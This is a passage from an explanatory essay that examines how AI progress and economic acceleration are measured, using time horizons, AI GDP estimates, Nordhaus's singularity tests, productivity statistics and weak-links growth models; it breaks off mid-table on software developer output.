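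### One technology, three curves

The apparent shape of AI progress depends on how it is measured. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compares METR's time horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Time horizons curve sharply upwards, while the ECI rises in roughly a straight line. Lewis argues that both graphs show essentially the same progress on different scales, and that neither scale measures capability itself.

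A small calculation shows how this can happen. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the kind of formula that METR uses to relate success to task length. In a simple case of it, a model with time horizon h completes a task that takes people time t with probability

p = h / (h + t).

Suppose the horizon starts at 4 minutes and quadruples every year, slightly faster than METR's long-run trend. An ability score like the ECI might rise by one point each time the horizon doubles.

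| Year | Ability score | Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 1 | 4 | 16 minutes | 21% |
| 2 | 6 | 64 minutes | 52% |
| 3 | 8 | 4.3 hours | 81% |
| 4 | 10 | 17 hours | 94% |

For the same models, progress is linear when measured by ability score, exponential when measured by time horizon, and S-shaped when measured by success rate. Someone who watched only the success rate would conclude in year 4 that progress was nearly over, even though the time horizon grew more that year than in any year before.

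Although the time horizon is measured in familiar units, equal increases in hours don't seem to be equal gains in capability. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Lewis points out, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. Equal multiples of the horizon don't seem to be equal gains either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

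Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it, because stretching one part of the scale can turn a steady trend into an acceleration or a slowdown. The choice of scale does not affect claims that one model is better than another, or that a model first passed a given test on a given date.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

If the singularity is defined as an intelligence explosion, the important measure is how much AI speeds up AI research. METR obtained unusual access to Anthropic to estimate this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further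 acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The comparison also has the units problem, because it relies on the ECI. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, and the size of a point depends on a curve that Epoch assumes.

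An experiment can avoid the index by measuring time directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result is clear, but it comes from one task with an easily measured goal, which differs from work such as choosing a research direction.

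Even a true doubling would not establish an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI must supply more research labour, the extra labour must increase total research effort, and that effort must produce better AI. He thinks the evidence for the first stage is now much stronger. He is less sure of the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back. Some of the recent speed-up may also have come from AI progress temporarily getting easier. Davidson therefore takes the findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is nearer, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

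### Pricing the output of AI

Another way to choose a unit is to use prices, as economists do to compare unlike goods. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses prices to estimate how fast AI output is growing in the United States.

The estimate of AI computing starts with the electricity that data centres use. That figure, the mix of chips and the power each type draws together give the number of hours the chips run. Multiplying those hours by rental prices gives spending on AI computing, and multiplying them by the chips' speed gives physical capacity. For lack of data, half the capacity is assumed to run models for users (inference) and half to go into research and training.

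Next they adjust for quality. For inference, they track the cheapest model at each level of test performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token, roughly a word of output, falls by 97 per cent a year. Answers also become about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price per answer falls by 94 per cent and a dollar buys about 16 times as much. Since spending grows about 2.4-fold a year, inference output grows about 39-fold.

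For training, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. Capacity roughly triples as well, so training output grows about ninefold. Averaging the two growth rates by their equal shares of spending gives AI output growth for 2024:

(3,798% + 782%) / 2 = 2,290%.

The inference figure combines three forces. More spending on data-centre capacity accounts for a factor of about 2.4, and more efficient chips for about 1.3. The remaining factor of about 12 comes mostly from algorithmic progress, which Korinek and McKelvey, in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, call the largest of the three.

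The better-known figure of 2,600 per cent is for "AI GDP". Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island that imports its electricity and labour. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. For 2025 they add 110 billion dollars of training to 164 billion of AI services, then subtract 23 billion for power and labour, which leaves about 250 billion.

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
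|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Capacity, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| AI GDP at current prices | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| AI GDP at 2023 prices, adjusted for quality | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31 trillion |

The last row shows what "quality-adjusted" assumes. Its figure of 31 trillion dollars is about the size of the American economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, and people bought it in 2025 only because it had become so cheap. A firm might pay 100 dollars to have AI summarise its most important reports. A year later, 100 dollars buys 16 times as many summaries of the same standard, so the firm has AI summarise everything. Output in the index rises 16-fold, but each extra summary may be worth little more than its new price,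 which is a sixteenth of the old one.

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that users may value extra speed and power a great deal up to a point and much less beyond it. The method also treats two models with equal test scores as equally useful, which Hong's results make doubtful. Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, but they think growth would be extraordinary even if they had overstated quality somewhat.

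Estimates of growth in AI output depend heavily on the price index. Korinek and McKelvey say that in official statistics even price falls of 20 to 30 per cent a year count as outliers. Assuming a 30 per cent price fall in 2024 instead of 94 per cent would cut the estimated growth in inference output that year from 3,800 per cent to about 250 per cent. They also calculate that the quality gains would have added at most 2 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of them had passed straight into final goods. Most of AI's output is an input to other production, so the actual effect could be far smaller.

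In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, computing capacity per dollar of spending rose by just under 30 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling about every two and three-quarter years. In 2001, Kurzweil put the doubling time at one year. The comparison is rough because the figures hold each chip's rental price constant and so miss any price cuts, but it does not support the idea that hardware progress is still speeding up.

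AI GDP itself does not show acceleration either. It grew by 2,600 per cent in 2024 and 2,658 per cent in 2025. These nearly equal rates are consistent with steady exponential growth, but two years are too few to rule out other patterns.

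## Measuring whether economic growth is accelerating

AI output can grow by thousands of per cent a year while the economy grows by two or three per cent, so testing for a singularity defined by economic growth requires evidence about the whole economy. The growth rate is the most direct evidence, but early in a take-off it might look much as it does in an ordinary boom. Economists have therefore looked for other quantities that should change if machines were starting to drive growth. Nearly all of this work uses data from the United States.

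### Nordhaus's six tests

In Nordhaus's model, growth takes off if firms can easily replace scarce labour with information capital, such as computers and software. Nordhaus derived five tests from this model and added a sixth to check whether faulty statistics were hiding a take-off.

Nordhaus began with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how far firms shift from workers to machines when machines become relatively cheaper. Suppose capital earns 40 per cent of income and the cost of machines halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as many machines per worker. That more than makes up for the lower price, so capital's share of income rises to 44 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.8, firms use only 1.7 times as many machines per worker, and capital's share falls to 37 per cent. A singularity in this model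 requires an elasticity above one, because only then do ever-cheaper machines account for a growing share of production. Nordhaus found that American estimates were close to one, and that the data could not reliably show whether the true value was above or below it. He rated the test ambiguous, although his model depends on this number more than on any other.

Productivity growth should also rise as a singularity approaches. American total factor productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s, then slowed sharply after 1970. It averaged 1.0 per cent a year between 2000 and 2014, so the test was clearly negative. Nordhaus noted that even a positive result would have been weak evidence, because productivity growth can rise for many other reasons.

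The third test is capital's share of national income, which should rise towards 100 per cent as machines replace workers. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes his threshold of 20 per cent a year when capital's share passes 80 per cent. The actual share had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus counted the rise as a weakly positive result, although housing and measurement problems may explain part of it.

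Newer data hardly change that date. According to the December release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7 per cent of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining share was about 47 per cent. If it rises by Nordhaus's 0.47 percentage points a year, it will reach 80 per cent in the mid-2090s.

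The fourth test is the ratio of capital to output, with better computers counted as more capital. This ratio should rise at an increasing rate if information capital is improving and accumulating quickly, but it had fallen slowly since 1960. The fifth test is information capital's share of all capital, which had grown, mainly because firms owned more software and other intellectual property. Nordhaus rated this test positive too, but he extrapolated that the share would take more than a century to reach 80 per cent.

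For the last test, he supposed that computers were improving much faster than the official figures recorded. Industries that use computers would then seem to get more and more output from the same inputs, so TFP outside the technology sector should grow rapidly. Up to 2014, it had not in most industries.

From these results Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near", as he had in the paper's first version in 2015. His dates deserve less weight than that conclusion, because he got them by extending straight lines. That method assumes that the trends will not speed up, which is the point in dispute. The dates are best read as estimates of when the trends would reach the threshold at their present pace.

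### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

In 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues turned this approach into a regular series, the Transformation Tracker. The series follows 12 indicators that should rise if AI is causing explosive growth, and it keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Tracking the economic singularity*, 2026).

They dropped the elasticity of substitution because nobody can produce consistent estimates of it quickly enough. They dropped unmeasured productivity for a similar reason, though they hope to add it later using the lab's own research on the value of free goods. The capital–output ratio had a deeper problem, because it could move in either direction. In the equation Y = AK from an earlier section, K/Y equals 1/A, which falls as technology improves. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise because he counted better technology as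 extra capital.

| What Nordhaus tested | His verdict | Treatment in the tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutability of capital for labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to estimate promptly |
| Productivity growth | Negative | TFP growth: neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Positive, threshold around 2100 | Strong |
| Capital–output ratio | Negative | Dropped, could move either way |
| Information capital's share of capital | Positive, threshold over a century away | Three series: two mild, one strong |
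| Unmeasured productivity | Negative | Dropped, no regular estimates |

The seven other indicators are new. Output growth and labour productivity growth are the most direct, and both were rated neutral in July, as was growth in energy consumption. Real interest rates and growth in electricity generation were rated mild. Real interest rates should rise if people expect rapid growth, as in Hanson's model.

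The last two indicators measure how much of each dollar spent on a good goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, across the good's whole supply chain. At 100 per cent, machines would make the good, and the machines that make it, without any paid human labour. For electronics this share was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry was below its earlier peak. Both indicators were rated neutral. They may be the most informative of the 12, because a self-sustaining machine economy would need computers that can build computers.

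For 1 July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated six of its twelve indicators neutral, four mild and two strong, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reported seven neutral, three mild and two strong for May. The change came from real interest rates, which moved from neutral to mild and were still neutral in the first version of the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. The lab promises monthly updates, but its page still showed the July ratings in late August, and no later set seems to be available.

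### How an indicator gets its rating

The capital share is a good example of the method because its "strong" rating is easy to misread. This example follows the lab's steps, using invented numbers for simplicity.

1. Convert the share into log odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), so that the statistics can treat it as a quantity with no ceiling. A share of 40 per cent becomes −0.405.
2. Fit a straight trend line to the data up to 2019, starting in most cases in 1997, and allow for the tendency of one high reading to follow another. Suppose the line passes through 40 per cent in 2010 and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year.
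3. Use the fitted trend to simulate many artificial histories, refit the line to each, and simulate values for the years after 2019. These values centre on the level of the line in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year.
4. Find the percentiles of the simulated values. If their standard deviation is 0.05 in log odds, the 20th percentile is a share of about 39 per cent, the 80th is 41 and the 95th is 42.
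5. Compare the latest one-year average with these cut-offs. A share of 39 per cent or less is contradictory evidence. Anything between 39 and 41 is neutral, from 41 up to 42 is mild, and 42 or more is strong.

Suppose the old trend continues. By 2026 the share is 43.2 per cent, and the rating is strong. If the simulated range had followed the trend instead of going flat, it would have centred on 43.2 per cent and the rating would have been neutral.

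The lab chose the flat range deliberately, so that a persistent trend counts as evidence and an indicator that had been falling must recover before it can earn a good rating. There is a case for this, since Nordhaus's model predicts a capital share that rises steadily for decades. But a "strong" rating then means only that an indicator is well above its 2010 level. In July, both strong ratings went to series that the lab described as continuing a historical upward trend, so they are weak evidence that AI has changed anything.

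### Kurzweil's growth forecasts against the record

Kurzweil's economic forecasts are easier to check. In 2001 he wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year, and that its long-term growth would continue at a "double exponential rate", which means that the growth rate itself would keep rising. If it had doubled every decade from 3.5 per cent, as he believed the pace of technological progress was doing, after 25 years it would have reached

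3.5% × 2^2.5 = 19.8%,

which is almost exactly Nordhaus's threshold. In 2025 the American economy grew by 2.2 per cent, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

Labour productivity did no better, and its growth rate has not doubled even once. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), it grew by 2.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007, by 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019, and by 2.2 per cent from 2019 to 2025. Kurzweil also predicted that recessions would be "shallow and short lived", but seven years later the United States entered its deepest since the Great Depression. FAI adds that he omitted the paragraph containing the growth forecast from later reprints of the essay. In his 2024 book he accepted that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s.

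Kurzweil's record is a reason to doubt that faster computers lead to faster growth. It is weaker evidence against newer forecasts, which mostly assume that AI will do work only people could do before. Elon Musk, for example, predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, which as of early 2026 meant by about the middle of 2027, and triple-digit growth within about five years. To see what would count as confirmation, FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since late 2020. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 per cent would fall well outside the model's 99 per cent range, but one at 5 per cent would not.

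### Is a take-off visible in American productivity?

Brynjolfsson thinks a more modest change has already begun. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his February 2026 argument in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". New figures had cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, yet output had kept growing, so output per hour must have risen quickly. Brynjolfsson put the increase at about 2.7 per cent, almost double the average of the previous decade. He thinks firms had spent years investing in AI and were now entering a "harvest phase", but he said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

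Brynjolfsson's figure was at the high end, but not unreasonable. Forecasters had expected GDP to grow at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter, but the first official estimate, published days after his article, was only 1.4 per cent, partly because of a government shutdown. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 per cent. Later that month the Bureau lowered this to 2.5 per cent, and gave 2.1 per cent for 2025 as a whole compared with 2024, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so 2025 was an ordinary year by post-war standards, though a good one compared with the 2010s. In July, Brynjolfsson's own lab rated labour productivity growth neutral.

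Even if productivity did speed up, AI need not be the cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics breaks labour productivity growth of 2.2 per cent in 2025 into three parts, which do not add up exactly because of rounding:

- 0.9 points from capital intensity, meaning more equipment and software per hour of work
- 0.4 points from labour composition, meaning a more experienced or better-educated workforce
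- 0.8 points from TFP

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of productivity growth most closely connected with better technology. It was 1.5 per cent in 2024 and almost halved in the year of the supposed take-off.

Changes in who works can raise average output per hour without making anybody more productive. Suppose ten workers each produce 50 dollars of output an hour and two each produce 20. The average is 45 dollars. If the two less productive workers leave, it rises to 50, an increase of 11 per cent. The Economist suggested that tighter immigration policy, which removed workers from farming and construction, and a sharp fall in temporary employment had similar effects.

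Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, emphasises hours of work in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He notes that labour productivity growth rose from about 1.3 per cent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 per cent since 2022. Output grew at much the same pace in both periods, while annual growth in labour input fell by about 1.3 percentage points. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 per cent a year to 5 per cent.

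AI could still explain the slower growth in hours worked if it lets firms produce the same output with fewer people. To test this, Luck compared industries using six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the measures predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022. A better predictor was how many surplus workers an industry had kept through 2020 and 2021 while waiting for demand to recover. Letting those workers go raises a firm's output per hour only once.

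This is the best evidence against Brynjolfsson's reading, but the detailed industry data on productivity end in 2024, so they can't rule out an effect in 2025 or 2026. Luck also argues that a technology boom should have sped up capital growth, which instead slowed compared with 2013–2019. But the slowdown depends on the years chosen. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, capital input grew slightly faster in 2019–2025 than in 2007–2019.

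The timing of the recent rise in productivity growth is another problem for the optimists. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve Board staff, found that the rise mostly began before generative AI spread. The staff consider AI's effect on productivity small so far, though they expect a large and lasting one eventually.

A rough calculation gives a ceiling for the early effect. The share of American working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent by mid-2025. Studies of real workplaces find that AI raises productivity by 15 to 30 per cent on average. The extra use could therefore have added at most

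1.6% × 15% = 0.24% to 1.6% × 30% = 0.48%

to output per hour. The Economist rounds this to between 0.25 and 0.5 percentage points, and thinks even that is too generous because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to productive use. The figures are also old by the standards of AI, and heavier use since then would raise the ceiling.

AI has a clearer effect on demand. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve model to compare the American economy with one without a data-centre boom. Data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the effect of the related rise in share prices, the total was 0.6 per cent. The extra demand also pushes up interest rates, which is a more ordinary explanation for the mild rating in Stanford's tracker than expectations of explosive growth.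 Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity too, but says people have to "squint" to see it.

Brynjolfsson expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, not to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine, according to the Chinese news report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026). That acceleration would be very welcome, but it would fall far short of a singularity as Nordhaus defines it. Even if Brynjolfsson is completely right about 2025, that would not mean a singularity is noticeably closer.

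### False positives and false negatives

Here, a false positive is a rise in growth or some indicator when no lasting change has begun, and a false negative is the lack of a rise when a lasting change has begun.

Growth in a single quarter often looks like acceleration when there is none. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, then cut the estimate to 0.3 per cent (Quartz, 2026). It raised its third-quarter estimate from 3.6 per cent to 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020. An annual rate of 4.9 per cent means that output per hour rose by about 1.2 per cent in three months, so small corrections to the data change the annual rate a lot. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew by 2.4 per cent. Business output also grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in that quarter, close to the rate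 that counts as unremarkable in FAI's model.

Recessions can mislead as well. Productivity jumped after those of 2001 and 2008–2009, when firms cut hours faster than output. And a large set of indicators will throw up a few alarms by chance. If nothing had changed and the 12 series in Stanford's tracker were independent, each would have a 5 per cent chance of a strong rating, and the chance of at least one would be

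1 − 0.95^12 = 46%.

The real series overlap, so this is only a guide, but one or two strong ratings should not impress anybody by themselves.

Waiting for more data reduces false positives but delays detection, and smaller changes take longer to detect. If productivity growth typically differs from its long-run average by 1.5 points in any one year, and the years are independent, then a nine-year average typically differs by 1.5/√9, or half a point. A rise from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent is twice that margin, so it would take about nine years to stand out clearly, while a jump from 2 to 20 per cent would be obvious in the first year. A gradual acceleration is harder to spot. In the earlier example of an economy with fully automated production, growth starts at 4 per cent and eventually exceeds any limit, but it rises by only 0.7 points in the first five years.

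The boom of the 1990s shows how easily people can miss a change in growth. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts American history into periods of high and low productivity growth. Using data up to the end of 2025, the probability of being in a high-growth period was 57 per cent based on labour productivity but 21 per cent based on TFP. Given only data up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way, the model produced similarly mixed results, with labour productivity again more encouraging than TFP. Economists at the time had even less information, because their figures had not yet been revised.

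The comparison is a good reason not to treat today's weak TFP growth as proof that no boom has begun, but it gives little reason to expect one, because it starts from a case known to have ended in a boom. A fairer test would also count the times when labour productivity outpaced TFP and no boom followed.

Other lags were much longer. Factories began to install electric motors in the mid-1890s, but according to ISG's *AI Value Is Everywhere Except for in the Outcomes*, the expected gains did not arrive until the early 1920s. Owners had at first attached the motors to plants designed for steam, and the large gains came when they redesigned the factories. Computers showed a similar lag. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Bove (2026), *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't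 more efficient*), and productivity growth picked up about eight years later. AI shows signs of a lag too. About 750 executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed reported larger productivity gains than researchers could find in measures such as company revenue, and the Fed explained that the output had yet to arrive.

A lag is a good defence of the claim that a singularity has begun only if it comes with a date by which growth should pick up. If AI's lag after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is as long as the computer's after Solow's remark, growth should pick up by about 2030, and its absence then would be real evidence against the claim. If AI follows electricity instead, the gains might not arrive until around 2050, and growth figures from the 2020s could neither support nor refute the claim. The next section discusses why such lags occur, along with other theories of slow growth.

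## Why fast technological change can leave growth slow

Growth may stay slow while technology advances because the gains are delayed, as they were for factory owners who put electric motors into buildings designed for steam. Other mechanisms would keep growth slow even after everyone had adopted the technology and learned to use it well. New goods can also slow measured growth, for reasons the next section explains.

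### Cheap computing and the knife-edge

In John Quiggin's view, people who worked with computers felt that technology had never moved so fast, while progress in most other fields had become very slow. In 2005, for example, he could download many books in minutes, but he waited six weeks for his copy of *The Singularity Is Near* to arrive by post from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for it to come by steamship.

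If computers double in power every two years, they become a thousand times more powerful in twenty. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, John Q (2005) argued that this could affect growth in two very different ways. Computers might do mostly the same jobs as before at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would fade to nothing. Or digital technology might take over one industry after another, and each would start to grow at computing's pace. This had already happened in communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent once the signals were digital.

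The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly people's purchases respond to its price. At an elasticity of 1, a lower price leaves total spending unchanged, because people buy just enough extra computing to offset it. When the price falls, total spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose computing accounts for 5 per cent of all spending, and its price falls by 40 per cent a year relative to everything else. With an elasticity of ε, the quantity people buy rises each year by a factor of 0.6^(−ε). Spending on computing, compared with spending on everything else, therefore changes by a factor of

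0.6 × 0.6^(−ε) = 0.6^(1−ε).

If ε is 1.5, people buy 2.15 times as much computing each year and spend 1.29 times as much on it. Over ten years, spending on computing rises from 5 to 64 for every 95 spent on other things, which makes it 40 per cent of all spending. The growth that computing adds to the whole economy is roughly this share times computing's rate of improvement, which here is 67 per cent a year, or 51 per cent with continuous compounding.

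| Elasticity | Share now | Share after 5 years | Share after 10 years | Growth added now | Growth added after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 1.5 | 5% | 16% | 40% | 2.6 points | 21 points |

Technology improves at exactly the same speed in all three rows. In the first it has almost stopped mattering to growth after a decade, and in the last the economy has passed Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent. (The starting figures are too generous. Computing would already be adding more than the whole of American growth in 2025, so the part of the economy where prices fall this fast must be smaller than 5 per cent.)

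Only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps growth steady, which is why Quiggin called the result a knife-edge. He suspected that there might be a reason for the elasticity to stay near 1. In weather forecasting, each further improvement of the same size multiplies the computing required. He had not worked the idea through, but it follows if the benefit of an amount of computing C is a × ln(C). People then buy computing until the last unit is worth its price p, so a/C = p and total spending pC is always a, which makes the elasticity exactly 1. If most uses of computing are like weather forecasting, even spectacular progress in computing will produce steady growth.

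Quiggin's 2005 estimate of the elasticity was "a bit greater than one, but not a lot". Figures from Korinek and McKelvey also suggest an elasticity above one for AI. The price of an answer of given quality fell by 94 per cent a year while spending rose 2.4-fold, which would imply an elasticity of about 1.3. That is probably too high, since many buyers were new to AI and would have spent more at any price. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a repost with a new introduction, says that nobody can tell yet. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform coding, mathematics and a few other fields while leaving the rest largely unchanged. In that case, he expects investors in data centres to lose most of their money.

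### Baumol's cost disease

The low-elasticity case is much older than AI. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol noticed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth expand, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* concludes that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

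Suppose an economy has 100 workers who make goods and provide care, and people always want one unit of care with each unit of goods. At first a worker can produce one unit of either, so 50 people work in each industry and the economy produces 50 units of each. Then factories become ten times as productive. About nine workers can now make the goods while 91 provide care, and output of each rises to about 91 units, a gain of 82 per cent. When factories become ten times as productive again, output rises from 91 to 99, a gain of 9 per cent. Even infinitely productive factories could not raise output above 100, because 100 workers can provide at most 100 units of care.

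A task can hold back growth even when machines can do it, because customers who are rich enough will pay for a person to do it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of baristas in Washington, who earned over $17 an hour plus tips even though machines can already pour coffee.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same logic to every task in the economy. In the simplest version of their model, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

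Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and it plays the same role as Quiggin's elasticity. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Any value below 1 makes the inner exponents negative, so a task with infinite output adds nothing to the sum. The tasks are "weak links", as in a chain. If machines did every task but one infinitely well, total output would equal the output of the one task left.

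The model gives a simple formula for perfect automation of part of the economy. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.7% gain | 2% gain | 6% gain |
| All cognitive work, a third of GDP | 14% gain | 50% gain | 238% gain |

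At σ = 0.3, infinitely good machines for all cognitive work would raise GDP by 19 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same figure from a later article by Jones, and notes that the gain would arrive over a few decades. Spread over 20 years, it would add less than one percentage point to annual growth.

That is too pessimistic, because the formula leaves the displaced office workers idle. Suppose that office work, all other work and capital each receive a third of income, and that every office worker moves into one of the other jobs and does it as well as the people already there. The amount of other work doubles, and the same model gives

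(1/3 × 2^(−7/3) + 1/3)^(−3/7) = 1.48,

a gain of 48 per cent. This is two and a half times as large as before, but over 20 years it still adds only about 2 percentage points a year. Retraining every accountant as a nurse or an electrician would also take a while.

Jones and Tonetti support the model with American data since 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. They also estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, 87 per cent of later TFP growth would not have happened.

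Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on how many tasks firms automate each year. No statistics on this exist, so they asked ChatGPT, and they call the resulting input heroic. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. That would make the forecasts much less reliable, though the idea of weak links would still hold.

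One set of forecasts assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth then reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be without any acceleration. The other set assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060 if machines eventually take over every task. This faster scenario already seems to fit the present poorly, since it starts from growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate.

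In the slower scenario, Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If machines eventually do all of them, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth ends up near 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. Yet growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so growth figures from the 2020s, or even the 2050s, would be almost no help in predicting whether an explosion was coming.

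In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a solution pays best. The model also does not let AI improve itself separately from the rest of technology, and it has no digital workers who multiply as companies invest in them. The objection about bottlenecks seems the most damaging, because it challenges the model's explanation of why weak links stay weak. The lack of digital workers matters less, since capital in the model can already replace a person at any task where it is cheaper. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) accepts much of the framework but expects automation to come sooner, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040,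 compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario.

### What programmers did with AI

Software is a good place to look for weak links, because programmers adopted AI early and the steps from writing code to shipping a product leave records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

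The gains shrank at every step. The figures below are for developers who used autocomplete, an interactive coding agent and an agent that works alone.

| Stage | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times, or 180% more |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
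| Releases | 1.3 times, or 30% more |

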